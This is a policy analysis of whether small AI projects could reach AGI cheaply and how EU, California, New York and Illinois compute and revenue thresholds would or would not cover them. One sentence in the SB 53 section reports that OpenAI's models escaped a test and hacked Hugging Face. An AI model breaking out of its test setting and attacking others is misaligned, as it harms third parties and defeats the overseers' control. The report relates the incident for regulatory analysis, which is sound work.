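| Transformer (the design behind language models) | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (each token uses part of the network) | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
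| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (steadies the numbers inside the network) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Combining both compute-independent methods with FlashAttention, a faster way to use a chip's memory, gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger one. All three methods were already public, so both a team with a few chips and every large lab could get this benefit for free.

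These experiments only partly support the distinction. The compute-dependent methods stopped hurting performance as the model grew, but at 110 million parameters they only matched the old methods. The evidence for their large gains comes from other researchers' published results. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank as the model grew, when by definition they should have stayed about the same. The researchers tested two sizes of very small model and didn't train them to completion, so the results can't establish how either group of methods behaves at the frontier.

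If the published estimates are roughly right, whoever has the most computing gains the most from the biggest advances. But as Sanderson and colleagues note, researchers may first identify a compute-dependent advance in small experiments. The original transformer matched or beat the best translation systems of 2017 with a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one A100 at full speed could finish in about three hours. A poorly funded team could plausibly invent the next transformer, but it would then have trouble using it before a better-funded competitor did.

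### Whether AI agents make up for a small staff

A team of ten might also get more done by handing research to AI agents. Most of the best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although its largest investigation was of a company with thousands of times more computing power than a small project has.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes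 the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

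Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on better methods as well as training compute, and AI research mainly speeds up the methods. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, progress in methods must speed up by

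2 + (growth from compute ÷ growth from methods)

where both growth rates are the old ones. If compute used to contribute between half as much as methods and the same amount, the answer is 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that

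progress in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times as much labor. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

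Under the same formula, a small team working on language models with a hundredth of a lab's labor and a ten-thousandth of its experiment compute would progress at √(1/100 × 1/10,000), or one-thousandth, of the lab's rate. If AI then made everyone's labor ten times as productive, both would speed up about 3.2 times, and the team would still progress at one-thousandth of the lab's rate.

In practice the lab might gain more, because running agents also takes computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing to run their AIs as ordinary users do. The companies also have stronger, unreleased models.

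By contrast, a project like Soar or NARS needs little computing power for its experiments. Computing hardly limits its progress, so ten times as much useful labor could mean nearly ten times as much progress. AI agents may therefore help non-scaling projects more than one would expect from their budgets, as long as the agents are good at the kind of research those projects need.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to a small team's situation. METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A small team could get that 1.8-fold speed-up by switching models. However, the pilot covered only one task, and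 anyone could check the result by timing the script.

AI is much less reliable when success is hard to check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* updated METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time. The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

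Other evidence supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in the OpenAI data and 41 times those in the Google data. The trend may be more reliable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changing the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way.

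Finding a new route to AGI mostly takes the kind of judgment that models lacked in these tests. An agent can write a new version of NARS and run it on a hundred games overnight, but somebody still has to decide whether NARS is worth pursuing and which results matter. If models get better at making these decisions, small teams that don't rely on scaling would be among the groups that benefit most.

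### How likely a small project is to succeed

Nobody can reliably calculate the probability that a project will reach AGI without large-scale training. The long record of failure is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Projects such as Soar have existed for about 45 years without producing AGI. If the whole field had the same chance of success each year, 45 failures in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6%. The true chance could be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone. The chance may also have changed over time, since computers have become much cheaper and AI can now write most of a project's code.

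Sceptics of AGI without large-scale training have stronger evidence than the historical record alone. Decades of work on designs that don't rely on scale have produced narrow successes, and the tiny recursive networks fit that pattern. Meanwhile, frontier models have become more general and show no clear sign of stalling. Many of the most valuable new methods seem to need a lot of computing power, and AI research agents help the richest labs at least as much as anyone else. If the sceptics are right, a small team might contribute an important idea, but a large lab would almost certainly be the first to turn it into AGI.

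The case for worry relies on how little anyone knows about undiscovered methods. The brain shows that general intelligence doesn't need a data center to run, and Byrnes's estimates put the training within reach of many groups. Dozens of projects are looking for such methods, and AI agents let each of them try more ideas. Only one needs to succeed, and it might do so without buying many chips or doing anything else an outsider would notice.

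The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years. Any one small project is very unlikely to reach AGI first, and all of them together are much less likely to do so than the large labs. But the evidence doesn't justify treating the chance as zero, especially over a decade or more. That chance would rise sharply if a small system learned several unrelated kinds of task from scratch, without human text or a separate design for each, which none has done in public. If Byrnes is right about how little work would remain after such a result, regulators might have only months to respond.

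## Training-compute thresholds and the falling cost of capability

A team that found a way to build AGI with little compute would probably escape compute thresholds before any other rule. The European Union and California have such thresholds in force, and the US federal government had one from 2023 to 2025. In all three cases, developers count their own compute. The rules differ in which operations developers must count, when they must notify anyone, and what happens next.

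### The EU AI Act

The EU has the lower threshold and the more detailed procedure. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must add up the operations. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes everything done to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026. Recital 112, in Mishcon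 de Reya's copy, explains that developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve computing power well in advance.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this to the Commission, or the model stays in the category. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

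The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, data, test results and number of users, among other things. A highly capable model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still be designated.

However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models that it knows about. Its 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. That figure is not a strict cutoff, but a reasoning program such as NARS is far below it and doesn't look much like the models the Act describes. An official who wanted to designate such a program would first have to show that it counts as a general-purpose AI model.

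### The US executive order and California's SB 53

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Companies training or planning to train a model above it had to tell the federal government about their training plans and security measures, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, an early example of a lower limit for a field where a smaller model might do serious harm.

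These figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department could change them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department finalized the rule.

California's SB 53 later set the same threshold as the revoked order, 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computing.

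SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice. When a covered developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers that also meet a revenue test have more duties, including publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

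| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | 10²⁶ |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |
| Synthetic data generation | Counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Notice of a large training run | Within two weeks | Reports on current and planned training | None |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |
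| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The Commerce Department | The legislature |

The last row matters because technical progress will make any fixed number out of date. An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

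OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered that hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November the state announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but the training-compute threshold is still 10²⁶ operations.

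### How quickly an ability falls below a threshold

Suppose that developers need C₀ operations today to train a model with a certain ability, and that better methods divide this requirement by g each year. After t years they need C₀ / gᵗ. Setting that equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(g)

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years if g is 3, or 1.3 years if g is 6. A developer could then train a model with the same capability without having to notify the EU.

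The lower rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, which corresponds to g between 1.8 and 5.3. The higher rate of about 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and another group of colleagues put many tests on one scale of ability and compared models' positions on that scale with their training compute.

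The table applies these rates, and the slow end of the first study's range, to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Compute available | Roughly what it takes | Years at g = 1.8 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 A100 chips for a year | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 A100 chips for a year | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10²² | One A100 chip for a year | 15.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |

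The chip figures assume that chips run at their full rated speed, so a real project would need several times as many. But chips also get cheaper. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, the money needed falls by a factor of 3.9 a year when g is 3, and 7.8 when g is 6. A hundredfold drop in cost would then take about 3.4 years in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

The rates may have changed since these studies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and nobody has a settled explanation. One company's loss curve is not enough reason to put a much higher g into the formula, but a rate measured up to 2023 could easily be too low by now.

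For small projects, the bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic. The formula uses the same g at every scale, but the advances that Sanderson and colleagues call compute-dependent do little for small training runs.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates for the rest, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to transformers, which improves efficiency more as models grow. The compute needed to train a model with a given ability could therefore fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations as quickly as the table suggests, but take much longer than it suggests to come within reach of a single chip.

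### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models took far less than that and that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

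California set SB 53's threshold at 10²⁶ operations to cover frontier models, and the Department of Technology's annual review is supposed to keep the definition at the frontier. Yet one of the leading labs spent a year releasing some of the world's best models, most of them trained with less compute than that. The law could miss small projects and still serve its purpose, but it was missing the kind of models it was written to cover.

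SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, because the law applies to developers as well as models. Anthropic would still have to report incidents involving that model, for instance. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models, so the company could skip the report for a very capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company might not.

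Anthropic hasn't said which of its models were above the threshold. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably were. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks several were below 10²⁶. Nobody outside the company can confirm either guess. California's review of its test has to consider whether outsiders can check the count, and the test does badly on that point if experienced observers can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

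The figures also affect the estimates of g. Studies of efficiency often rely on outside estimates of training compute because companies rarely publish their own. If those estimates were too high for recent models but about right for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the studies found.

The EU's threshold holds up better because it is lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt in California but used five times the compute needed to meet the EU's threshold. Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold for large developers, but the department stopped taking public comments for its first review on June 1, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

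The problem may be worse for international agreements. backslashN pointed out that some proposals would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less computing than the planners thought, more clusters are big enough to train one, and some may be unmonitored. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

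Frontier training is still too expensive for a small project. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips a full year at 40% of their rated speed. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a neolab could easily afford but a university group or a hobbyist could not. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the cost of discovering Anthropic's unpublished methods.

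### Why two equal totals can mean different abilities

A training-compute threshold counts every operation equally. That was a reasonable simplification when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI, which wrote about the problem in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

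Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believed OpenAI had built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard math problems. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and using that compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer, as well as from the training.

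The Chinese company DeepSeek achieved a similar jump with R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

Both the EU and California count post-training compute toward their thresholds. They can still misjudge how capable a model is, because a model with a small amount of very productive post-training can have used less total compute than a weaker model that was only pre-trained. The cheapest option for a small team is to take a capable model released by someone else and do only the post-training.

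The law treats that team leniently. In California, a person is a frontier developer only if the computing power they use themselves, or intend to use, reaches the threshold. If someone fine-tunes a downloaded model, only the fine-tuning counts toward it. Similarly, under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than any small project is likely to use.

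### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" and gains much of its ability without repeating the teacher's training. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

Such a project uses computing to train the teacher, to run it to produce examples, and to train the student. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all of which the teacher processes. At six operations per parameter per token for training and two for running, the three totals are as follows.

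| What the company counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also running the teacher | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also training the teacher | 1.36 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The same student model could be exempt everywhere, covered only in Europe or covered in both places, depending on how much compute the company counts. SB 53's definition mentions only the original run and later changes to the model, so the first row seems to apply. The EU counts the generation of synthetic data, so the second row is more likely to apply there. Neither law clearly requires the count in the third row.

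If the company has a teacher above the threshold, the authorities already have a reason to watch it. A small project that uses someone else's teacher is harder to catch. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

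That total is one four-millionth of California's threshold. But most of the ability came from two large companies that had already paid to develop it. A project like this can spread or improve an ability cheaply, but it builds on the large developers' work and is unlikely to go far beyond them.

Lawmakers could write distillation into the definition, as the New York legislature did in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This rule would cover a commercial copy of a frontier model but not the s1 team's work.

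Synthetic data creates a related gap, because the student learns from text that another model has written, and generating that text can take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4 it took computing equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, which is unusually high. Some developers also have models build whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and scoring rules, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 did. Even under a law that counts synthetic data, it may be unclear whether the computing used to build these environments counts.

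The same question applies to reward models, separate models that score a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. Their quality greatly affects what the student learns, and developers may have to generate millions of answers to train one. Epoch AI found that regulators' usual totals left out all of this compute.

### Computing spent when the model runs

A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. The model might reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or search through possible moves. Neither threshold includes the operations used to run the model after release.

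Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well. Conversely, a developer could cut training compute tenfold and make up for it with about 15 times as much compute per move.

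Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson reviewed several techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), including some for language models. Developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by increasing the compute used to run the model tenfold or somewhat more. This was most useful where a computer could check answers easily, as with code that can be tested. The trade has limits, since extra compute at run time won't give a model knowledge it lacks, such as knowledge of chemistry.

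To see what this could mean for a threshold, suppose the Hex ratio applied to a language model with 100 billion parameters. The developer trains it with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, a reduction of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An answer of 10,000 tokens normally takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce. Using 15 times as much compute adds 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer, so the model would have to produce about three billion answers before the extra compute matched the reduction in training compute.

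A company with hundreds of millions of users would quickly reach three billion answers, so it has a good reason to train more. A small project that wants only a few thousand excellent answers would use less compute in total by training less and using more compute on each answer. The ratio for language models may be quite different from the one for Hex, but this would still be true for the small project even if the ratio were 150 instead of 15.

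Tools widen the gap further. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a model to a programmer's files and software, which makes it much better at programming without additional training. Epoch AI therefore warns that the difference between a bare model and the complete system around it is likely to grow. It still considers training compute useful as a first filter.

### Why large developers usually arrive first

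More efficient training helps large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that anyone with a fixed budget can reach a higher level.

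Suppose a large lab can use 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run and a small company can use 10²⁴. A new method makes both ten times as efficient. The small company can now do what used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, while the lab can do what used to take 10²⁷, which nobody could do before. The lab still discovers the new ability first, and the small company follows when efficiency has improved another hundredfold. By the earlier formula, that takes 4.2 years at g = 3 or 2.6 years at g = 6.

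A threshold that covers only the largest developers could therefore still protect the public from smaller ones, as long as somebody uses the time before the smaller ones catch up. If a frontier lab found that its model could hack into power stations, it could warn the government, and the operators would have a few years to repair their systems before a hobbyist could train something similar. For this reason, Pilz, Heim and Brown want large developers to look for dangerous abilities and share what they learn.

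Recent history mostly supports them. For example, the frontier labs soon overtook the tiny recursive networks, and most of the famous advances in general ability have come from developers with large amounts of compute. The theory also fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest efficiency gains benefit large training runs most.

But the delay can be much shorter than the formula implies. A small team doesn't have to train its own model if a company publishes the weights of a good one, and open models have recently been only months behind the frontier. Distillation also shortens the delay. The argument also depends on the first developer recognizing a dangerous ability and reporting it. Kaplan's figures make that less certain in California, because a lab could discover the ability with a model it doesn't have to report to the state.

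Secrecy, however, could make a small team's g lower than that of the labs, because labs no longer publish many of their best methods and the team may have to rediscover them. A lower g would make it safer to exempt the team for longer, but secrecy also makes it harder for a regulator to judge when the exemption should end.

### When the argument fails for non-scaling projects

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument depends on everyone using roughly the same methods. If a non-scaling project succeeds with a different method, the labs' earlier models may provide no warning, because their development didn't go through the same stages.

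On Byrnes's assumptions, training a brain-like system takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Because C₀ is already smaller than T, the formula gives a negative number of years. Neither threshold would ever have covered the project, so nobody would have had a period of regulated development to learn from.

If a large lab then copied the method, the labs would regain their lead, but the warning would still have been lost, because the small project would already have had the system for weeks or months. If Byrnes is right about how fast such a system would improve, those weeks or months could be the period that matters.

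How badly the argument fails depends on what the new system can do. If a future version of Soar learned to write software about as well as today's frontier models, it would be a major scientific result but would add little danger, because companies have been defending themselves against models with that ability for some time, and the flaws they have already fixed would stay fixed against any kind of program. The danger is greatest if the small project reaches an ability that no frontier model has.

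Even then, only some of the labs' safety work would carry over. Tests of whether a system can help make a weapon would still be useful, but methods for monitoring a language model's written reasoning wouldn't help much with a system that doesn't reason in words. Its developers might have to develop new monitoring methods with a staff of five.

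## Rules that depend on a company's revenue or size

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models above a compute threshold, and it requires more of those with higher revenue. New York and Illinois have copied this arrangement. It works for companies that already sell a lot of AI, but it requires very little of a lab that trains a very large model with billions of dollars from investors and has nothing to sell.

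### How SB 53 combines the two tests

A developer above SB 53's compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's copy of the law defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under the same control.

The affiliate rule stops a company from avoiding the revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales and selling them through another. It also has some odd results, such as counting a supermarket chain's sales toward the $500 million when the founder of an AI lab also controls the chain.

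Steptoe, a law firm, suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That depends on whether the investor controls the company, and SB 53 doesn't define control. US securities rules treat it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, which a shareholder can have with less than half the shares. An ordinary minority stake probably wouldn't amount to control, even if it were worth billions and the investor were one of the world's largest companies.

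The test also takes effect late, because it uses the previous year's revenue. A lab that launched its first product in January 2027 and earned $500 million by March would not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer below the revenue test | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
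| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and give them an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

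The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. These facts are not enough to tell whether the model is dangerous.

The limit on fines in the last row weakens the rules in all the others. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold breaks the law if it hides a serious incident, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to fine it. Employees can sue over retaliation, and other laws still apply. Otherwise, the state mostly relies on the developer to comply.

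### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with its own law in July. Dunne (2026) says the three laws look intentionally coordinated. All three use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and their definitions are almost identical. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

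| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Large developers need a yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic research at New York universities | None |
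| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The biggest difference in Illinois's law is its audit requirement. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, no other state has one. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and checks whether the developer has followed both the law and its own framework. A developer below the revenue threshold does not need a framework or an audit.

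The same threshold determines who must register. In New York, a large developer must give the state its addresses, its contacts and, if it is privately held, the names of everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The state publishes a list of registered developers. A frontier developer with little revenue doesn't have to register, so an official who used the list to find out who is training frontier models would miss it.

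The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, describes them as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description is accurate for large developers. It is only partly accurate for other frontier developers, which are not required to have a safety framework and must disclose little beyond the basic facts.

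### A lab with billions and no revenue

Suppose a lab in California has raised several billion dollars, employs a hundred people and has never sold anything. It trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. None of the three laws depends on how many people it employs.

In California the lab becomes a frontier developer on the day training starts. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. It doesn't have to tell the state about the training run. If it uses the model only inside the company, it doesn't have to publish anything either, because the report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others.

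Summaries of risks from internal use would help with oversight of a secretive lab like Safe Superintelligence, but only large frontier developers have to send them. A lab that doesn't release its models is unlikely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The law firm Clark Hill describes the reach of the Illinois law similarly. Neither law is likely to apply while the model stays on the lab's computers in California. If the lab later offers the model free to the public, it must publish the same basic facts under all three laws and report incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It still needs no framework, registration or audit, and none of the states can fine it under these laws for failing to report.

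Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on details that have little to do with the model.

If the training run uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead, the lab has no duties under any of the laws. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold but don't require it. As Anthropic's figures for 2026 showed, a model trained with that much compute can be among the best in the world.

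If a large private university trains the model, its duties may increase. The laws count all gross revenue, not just revenue from AI, and a big university with a hospital can take in billions of dollars a year, so it could be a large frontier developer in California or Illinois. New York's law would exempt a university in the state for academic research, but not one in Boston that offered its model to New Yorkers. The Illinois law might not cover a state university at all, because it defines a "person" mainly in terms of private individuals and nongovernmental organizations. These points about universities would not apply to an independent company that only rented rooms on a campus.

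If a large company buys the lab, the buyer becomes an affiliate and its revenue counts. The heavier duties appear to begin as soon as the sale closes, although Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before its audit duty starts. The same hundred people would still be working on the same model with the same safeguards. A buyer could avoid this by hiring the staff and licensing the technology, much as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024, because the original lab would then have no new affiliate.

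### The case for revenue tests

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the most detailed case for revenue tests. It invests in AI start-ups and was an early backer of Safe Superintelligence, so it stands to gain from rules that spare companies without revenue, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that the cost of a model is often impossible to determine. One company may spend $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million pre-training. Their most extreme example is a small DeepSeek model built on one of Meta's. They estimate that its final training run cost less than $1,000, but that including all related research at both companies would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A $100 million cost threshold could therefore cover the model or exclude it,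 depending on which costs officials counted.

Revenue is much easier to establish. A company already keeps accounts for tax purposes, and on January 1 it knows roughly what it earned in the previous year. Appenzeller and Perault add that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up would have to divert money from building its product. They also think compute thresholds go out of date too quickly.

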